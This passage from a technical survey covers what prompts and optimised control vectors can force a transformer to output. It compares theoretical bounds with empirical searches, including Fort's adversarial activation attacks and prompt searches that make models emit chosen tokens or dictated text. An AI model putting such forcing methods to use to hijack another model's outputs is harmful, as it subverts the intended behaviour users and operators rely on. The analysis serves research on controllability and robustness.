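The condition is even harder to meet than for one layer. In the earlier example with width 4,096 and 32 heads per layer, one layer's attention could add as much as 2,048 to the length of the vector. Over 32 layers, attention alone could add as much as 65,536, so the condition could exclude a token only if x were longer than that. The limit grows in proportion to depth rather than exponentially, but is still far too large to be useful at these sizes.

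The two-step result doesn't directly exclude any two-token text either. A language model normally chooses a token and takes that token's vector from a table as its next input, instead of feeding its output vector back in. By the same inequality, the second output must then be close to this table vector, but again only to within B_total.

Jiang and Haghtalab show that when a robot's transformer receives a new observation before choosing each action, almost every sequence of action vectors is reachable. This is because whoever controls the observations can choose a new input vector for each target. A text generator receives no new input between its outputs, so the prompt has to determine them all in advance.

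### One prefix for many texts

So far, the controller could choose a new prefix for each text. Prompt tuning usually learns one prefix for a whole task, which is harder because the same prefix must produce the right outputs for many texts.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) proves that a prefix can't change the relative attention among the text's tokens. As in the first worked example, the prefix takes attention from all of them in the same proportion, so it can only bias the head's output.

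This restriction applies to a head whose text vectors are fixed. From the second layer on, those vectors depend on the prefix, so the proportions can change too. The restriction still matters because retraining a head's weights can change the proportions directly. Petrov and colleagues therefore conclude that learned prefixes are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning.

The earlier head, in which every token is its own value and all the text tokens have equal scores, gives an example of what this rules out. Text A has 15 copies of (0, 1) and 5 of (0, −1), as before, and text B has 10 of each. Without steering, the head's output at a (0, 1) token is (0, 0.5) for text A and (0, 0) for text B.

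Suppose we want to swap these outputs. Either change is possible by itself. Ten copies of (0, −1) move text A's output to (0, 0), and twenty copies of (0, 1) move text B's to (0, 0.5). But no single prefix does both. The two texts have the same g and the same query, so any prefix takes the same control share p and adds the same contribution in both. The difference between the outputs is always

(1 − p) × (0, 0.5)

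A prefix can shrink this difference but can't reverse it, however many control tokens it has.

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result of this kind. For a single transformer layer, including its feed-forward block, they construct sets of texts and target outputs that no prefix of any length can fit exactly. The texts share some input tokens. Among other conditions, the proof requires full-rank attention matrices and target outputs that the feed-forward block can produce. These conditions exclude cases in which prompt tuning would fail for trivial reasons.

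Wang and colleagues also compare how many trainable values different methods need to fit n examples exactly in a single layer. For prompt tuning, the number grows at least in proportion to n. LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, can do it with a number that grows at most in proportion to n. Both numbers could therefore grow in proportion to n, so the result doesn't show that prompt tuning always needs more values than LoRA.

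Wang and colleagues give conditions under which prompt tuning a transformer with several layers can fit only data that comes from an invertible function, which never gives two different inputs the same output. Classification gives many texts the same label, so a model that met these conditions would be badly restricted. The paper proves that the conditions are sufficient for this limit, but a particular trained model may not satisfy them.

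However, a failure to fit a whole task doesn't make any one output unreachable, as the two texts above show.

Pretraining can restrict prompting in another way. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) describe a well-trained predictor as assigning probabilities to possible tasks and updating them on the prompt. A prompt can concentrate these probabilities on fewer tasks, but no such update can produce certain target tasks. Suppose a model has learned to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias, all equally common. A prompt of tosses can concentrate the probabilities around one bias. It can't make the model assign probability only to biases of 20% and 80% heads, because updating on tosses always gives a distribution with a single peak. Genewein and colleagues argue that only changing the weights can overcome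 such limits. However, their theory is about ideal predictors and ordinary updating, and may not describe a real network given a prefix of arbitrary vectors.

### Long prefixes that work as lookup tables

With a long enough prefix, a transformer with suitable weights can nevertheless approximate any continuous function, meaning one whose output changes only slightly when its input does. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove this in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. They also show that a prefix on a single attention head is enough, and they give bounds on the prefix length needed for a given accuracy.

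This is consistent with the limits on single layers because the results are about different tasks. One head can compute a complicated function of one vector, the token whose output we read, because that vector determines how much attention each control token gets, but the head can't use the prefix to combine the other text tokens in new ways. The construction needs more layers for functions of a whole text. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes that the required depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

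To see how a prefix can encode a function, suppose a head should compute x² for any x between 0 and 1. Use 11 control tokens, one for each of the points z = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Give each control token the value z² and let its score be

−(x − z)² / (2h²)

The width h sets how quickly the score falls as z moves away from x. If h is 0.05 and x is 0.33, most of the attention goes to the control tokens for 0.3 and 0.4. The weighted average of their values, with small contributions from the others, is 0.110. The correct answer is 0.109. (This ignores the attention that the text token gives itself.)

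An ordinary dot product can produce these scores. Expanding the square gives a term in x² that is the same for every control token, so the softmax cancels it. The remaining terms are the dot product of the query (x, 1) with the key (z/h², −z²/(2h²)). The longest key in this example has length 447. A finer approximation requires more control tokens and a smaller h, and halving h quadruples the length of the longest key.

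Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, use this method with a single attention layer with random weights. They choose prompt vectors that make the layer reproduce kernel regression, a standard statistical technique that predicts a value by averaging nearby examples. The untrained layer can approximate any function that meets a mild smoothness condition, given a suitable prompt for that function. Hsu and Lai find a trade-off between the length of the prompt, the length of its vectors and the width of the model.

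Their result matters for interpreting the others. If a random network can compute almost any function when given the right vectors, universality is not evidence that a model has learned anything, because the prefix can contain the whole answer. The Self-Attention Control Theorem is consistent with universality because it fixes the number and maximum length of the control tokens, while universality proofs let one or both grow as the required accuracy increases.

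The number of control tokens can also grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Eleven points per input give 121 combinations for two inputs and about 26 billion for ten. Hsu and Lai's rates depend on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates, so fewer tokens suffice when the inputs vary in only a few ways.

### Transformers built for the proof

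Wang and colleagues prove universality by building a transformer that treats the prompt as an index. Their target functions take a text of m vectors to m output vectors, and the outputs can't change faster than a fixed multiple of the inputs. The construction has three steps:

1. Round every input and output coordinate to a grid, leaving a finite number of possible functions.
2. Assign a different prompt to each function.
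3. Build a transformer that reads the prompt, identifies the function and applies it to the text.

Each layer needs only two heads of size 1 and a feed-forward block with four hidden units, but the network may need a great many layers. One such transformer works for all the target functions, and only the prompt changes.

We can calculate the prompt length from the first two steps. If each of d coordinates has 10 possible values, a text of m tokens has N = 10^(dm) possible versions. There are N^N ways to assign an output to each version, and giving each assignment its own prompt requires prompts of mN tokens. That is 10 tokens for a text of one token with one coordinate, and 20,000 for two tokens with two coordinates each. The target functions exclude some of these assignments, so a better index could use shorter prompts, but the construction clearly does not describe practical prompts.

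The theorem also averages error over all inputs, so the constructed model may be badly wrong on a small fraction of texts.

A special activation function can reduce the number of prompt tokens needed. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) constructs an eight-layer transformer with at most eight heads that approximates continuous functions from short prompts. Its first feed-forward block uses an activation, not used in ordinary language models, that lets a network of fixed size approximate any continuous function.

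*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt acts as a program that the transformer runs. Fixed weights therefore don't necessarily limit what prompts can achieve, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for weights learned from text.

### How the results compare

The upper bounds in the table also hold for real tokens, but the lower bounds may not, because they rely on vectors that may not correspond to any tokens.

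| Source | Result | Type of bound | What the controller chooses | Weights covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Limited number of texts from m prompt vectors | Upper | A whole prompt of bounded vectors | Any, including trained |
| Meyer and colleagues | Limited number of texts from prompts of any length | Upper | A whole prompt of bounded vectors | Any that meet an extra precision assumption |
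| Jiang and Haghtalab | Every output vector has an input | Lower | Any vector at every position | Any, if normalisation comes before each block |
| Jiang and Haghtalab | Some pairs of generated vectors are impossible | Upper | A whole prompt of any vectors | Any, if normalisation comes before each block |
| Petrov and colleagues, 2023 | A prefix can't change relative attention within the text | Upper | One prefix of any vectors | Any, for a head with fixed text vectors |
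| Wang and colleagues | No prefix fits certain sets of texts and outputs | Upper | One prefix of any vectors for all texts | Single layers that meet the stated conditions |
| Petrov and colleagues, 2024 | One head with a prefix can approximate any continuous function | Lower | One long prefix of vectors for all inputs | Suitable weights |
| Hsu and Lai | A prompted random layer can approximate smooth functions | Lower | One prompt of vectors for all inputs | Random, untrained |
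| Wang and colleagues | One transformer can approximate every function in a large class | Lower | One very long prompt of vectors for all texts | Built for the proof |

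## What prompt searches found, compared with the bound

Bhargava and colleagues also measured how often a prompt of at most ten real tokens can make a trained model choose a given next token. They tested three models from 2023. The imposed texts were passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each passage and target token, a program tried many candidate prompts and kept the ones that made the target more likely.

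The table gives the share of targets for which the program found a working prompt.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the article | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn uniformly from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row comes from 5,000 passage-target pairs for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. The second row covers only 25 passages (10 for Falcon-40b), each with 75 targets, so other passages could give noticeably different percentages. The third row comes from 616 pairs.

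The true next token is easy to elicit because training teaches a model to rank it high. Most uniformly drawn tokens make no sense after the passage, but prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the model's lowest-ranked tokens its top choice. Among the uniformly drawn tokens that the program could elicit, a token's original rank barely predicted how long the prompt had to be. Its original probability was also a poor predictor, except that very likely tokens never needed long prompts.

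### When a failed search is a proof

The search failed for 330 of the 616 uniformly drawn targets, or 53.6%. These failures neither confirm nor refute the theorem. The program tried at most about 26,000 of the 1.5 × 10^48 possible ten-token prompts, so a working prompt could exist for each of the 330.

Single-token prompts are an exception because the program tried the whole vocabulary, so a failed search proves that no such prompt works. An upper bound for one control token could therefore be checked against exact results.

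As the maximum prompt length grew, the logarithm of the failure rate fell roughly in a straight line, meaning that each extra token removed about the same proportion of the remaining failures. Bhargava and colleagues ask whether this pattern holds outside the range they tested. Some decline was inevitable, since a limit of ten tokens also allows every shorter prompt. The theorem doesn't predict the shape of the curve, which also depends on how well the search worked at each length.

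### The comparison nobody made

Bhargava and colleagues did not compute their threshold kγ on any trained model, so they give no value to compare with these percentages. We can still work out how much the theorem could have excluded.

The threshold can exclude a target only if some imposed token's score is within ln(m/k) of the score ceiling α. With ten control tokens (k = 10) and the longest passages (m = 32), ln(m/k) is about 1.2. For passages of ten tokens or fewer, k ≥ m, so the threshold excludes nothing. In Llama-2-13B, a later model from the Llama family, Emadi measured a gap between scores and α of more than 1,000 for at least one head in every layer. The threshold would therefore probably have excluded nothing in these experiments.

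Since the theorem covers only one head, a direct comparison would involve computing the threshold for a single first-layer head on a passage, then searching for control vectors that bring the head's output as close as possible to the excluded targets. This would measure how loose the theorem is but couldn't refute it, since the theorem has a proof.

### What a correct bound must allow

Successful searches are more informative than failed ones, because any correct upper bound on whole-model reachability has to allow every target that a prompt reached.

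For Falcon-7b and ten control tokens, a correct bound cannot rule out about 46% of the vocabulary, averaged over passages like these. With 616 pairs, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Allowing for this error, the bound could exclude at most about 58% of tokens, and only about 11% of the 75 most likely ones. A claim that no ten-token prompt can elicit a particular plausible word will therefore usually be false.

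A bound has more room to exclude implausible tokens, but a low rank can't be enough to exclude a token, since prompts reached tokens of every rank. A useful bound would have to account for the directions in which a prefix can push the final vector, as the sharper tests for one-layer models do.

All of this concerns a single output token. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to future work.

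### Fort's scaling law

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many output tokens a controller can dictate exactly. Instead of choosing real tokens, he changed the vectors of the first a tokens right after the token table, with no limit on the size of the change. The targets were strings of random tokens. For each a, he estimated the target length t_max at which half the attempts succeeded, and found

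t_max = κ a

The constant κ depends on the model. It was 24 in Pythia-70m and 128 in Pythia-1.4b, but only 105 in the larger Pythia-2.8b.

Fort found that the number of output tokens a controller can dictate grows in proportion to the number of control tokens. The theorem's threshold kγ also grows in proportion to the number of control tokens, but it is a length that the theorem compares with part of one head's output. The theorem doesn't imply that doubling this length doubles the number of output tokens a controller can dictate. Also, in most of Fort's runs the controller could change every vector in the context, so there was no fixed text before the output.

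Fort's own explanation is that the controller has a certain number of free coordinates and each dictated token uses up some of them. He tested this on Pythia-1.4b by allowing changes to only a fraction of the coordinates. Halving the fraction had about the same effect as halving the number of vectors. In the theorem, a control vector with half its coordinates fixed still counts as one control token and can still have length M_u. Meyer and colleagues note that Fort's results resemble theirs, and they expect that their counting argument, which doesn't involve attention, could be adapted to his setting.

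One of Fort's experiments can be compared with the theorem's formula. He put random text between the altered vectors and the output of Pythia-70m. The constant κ hardly changed for up to 100 tokens of text, then fell slowly to about 8 at 2,000 tokens. If the scores stay similar, going from 100 to 2,000 tokens multiplies g by 20, which divides the threshold by 20, but κ fell only by a factor of about three. This makes kγ a poor guide to how control weakens as the text gets longer, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, since an upper bound needn't follow the quantity it limits.

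Real tokens give much less control than free vectors. Fort also replaced the first tokens of a random 40-token text with real tokens chosen by a greedy search. In Pythia-70m, forcing a chosen output half the time took about 12 replacements for one output token, 17 for two and 33 for four. He estimates that controlling each output token takes roughly eight input tokens, whereas a counting argument alone would allow one.

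The figure of 12 is close to what Bhargava and colleagues found for uniformly drawn tokens, where a ten-token prompt was enough in 46% of cases. This may be a coincidence, since Falcon-7b has about 100 times as many parameters and the texts and searches also differed.

### Newer models and better searches

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, introduced the cramming procedure that Meyer and colleagues later used. They counted a text as a success if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly. With one vector in Llama-3.1-8B, the longest successful texts had 1,568 tokens for book passages and 792 for random words. Capacity grew nearly in proportion to the number of vectors, and in Llama-3.2-1B it rose from 512 tokens with one vector to 7,168 with sixteen, or 448 per vector.

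Although the random texts were shorter, the vector removed almost as much of the model's uncertainty about them (within 7% for Llama-3.1-8B). This suggests that a vector can carry a roughly fixed amount of information.

Kuratov and colleagues scored each token with the correct earlier tokens already in place, so each text is a series of reachability tests with one control vector, in which the fixed text grows by one token at a time. The vector could have any length at the input, but normalisation gives it a standard length before the attention in each layer. In the random texts, a single vector passed about 99% of these tests, even with hundreds of fixed tokens between it and the output. Any correct whole-model bound for one free vector must therefore allow nearly all of these outputs.

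The 99% criterion overstates how much text the model can generate by itself, because the remaining errors tend to fall on the first two tokens, and after a wrong start the model continues with a different text. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore lengthened the target one token at a time and required every token to be right at each step. With this method, one vector reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens of book text in Llama-3.1-8B, 774 in Qwen3-8B and 512 in Qwen3-4B.

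Their experiments also show that a failed search can be misleading. In a second version of the search, they wrote the vector as Wz + b and adjusted the matrix W and the vectors z and b together. Any vector can be written this way, so the new form changes the search path but not the reachable set.

| Model | Tokens reproduced, first search | Tokens reproduced, second search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 1,697 |
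| Pythia-1.4B | 430 | 500 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 957 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 214 | 697 |

The first search's stopping point underestimated the limits of SmolLM2 and Gemma by a factor of about three. The values in the second column may also be too low.

Tarasov and colleagues also cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them. Qwen3-8B could still reproduce 119 tokens from one vector with a single layer, 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight. A vector can control more of the output when the model has more layers, but even one layer allows a great deal of control if the vector can be chosen freely.

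*GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for estimating which outputs a generative model can be steered to, tests ordinary requests rather than optimised prompts. It compares properties of the output, such as its length, with what the prompt asked for. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B generally followed the request whatever the initial prompt was, while other models' results depended more on that prompt. A model that fails to follow a plain request might still produce the requested output after an optimised prompt, so these results are also lower bounds on the range of outputs that prompts can produce.

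### How much attention one vector takes

The displacement bound depends on the control share. Tarasov and colleagues found that a single optimised vector took 20–60% of the attention in some layers, whether the target text had 32 or 512 tokens. The vector came first in the input, where many models direct a lot of attention anyway, so the optimisation may not account for all of the attention it received.

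A large share of attention makes a large shift possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the control token's value may be close to the unsteered output. The shift may also point in a direction that later layers hardly use.

To find out where the vector mattered, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to it in Llama-3.1-8B, one layer at a time. Blocking it in one of the earliest layers badly damaged the reproduction of the text, but blocking it in any of the late layers, where the vector received the most attention, made almost no difference.

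The same pattern appeared in a side effect of the vector. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, placing the optimised vector before the passage reduced accuracy from 61.9% to 40.8%. Blocking layers cumulatively from the first one up returned accuracy to normal after only a few layers, but blocking from the last one down didn't restore it until the blocking reached the early layers. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B gave similar results.

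The measured attention shares are well below the nearly 100% that a single token could take under a realistic score ceiling. Using them in the displacement bound would give smaller numbers, but these would not be guaranteed limits, because the optimisation was selecting for vectors that reproduce a text. A different vector might take a much larger share.
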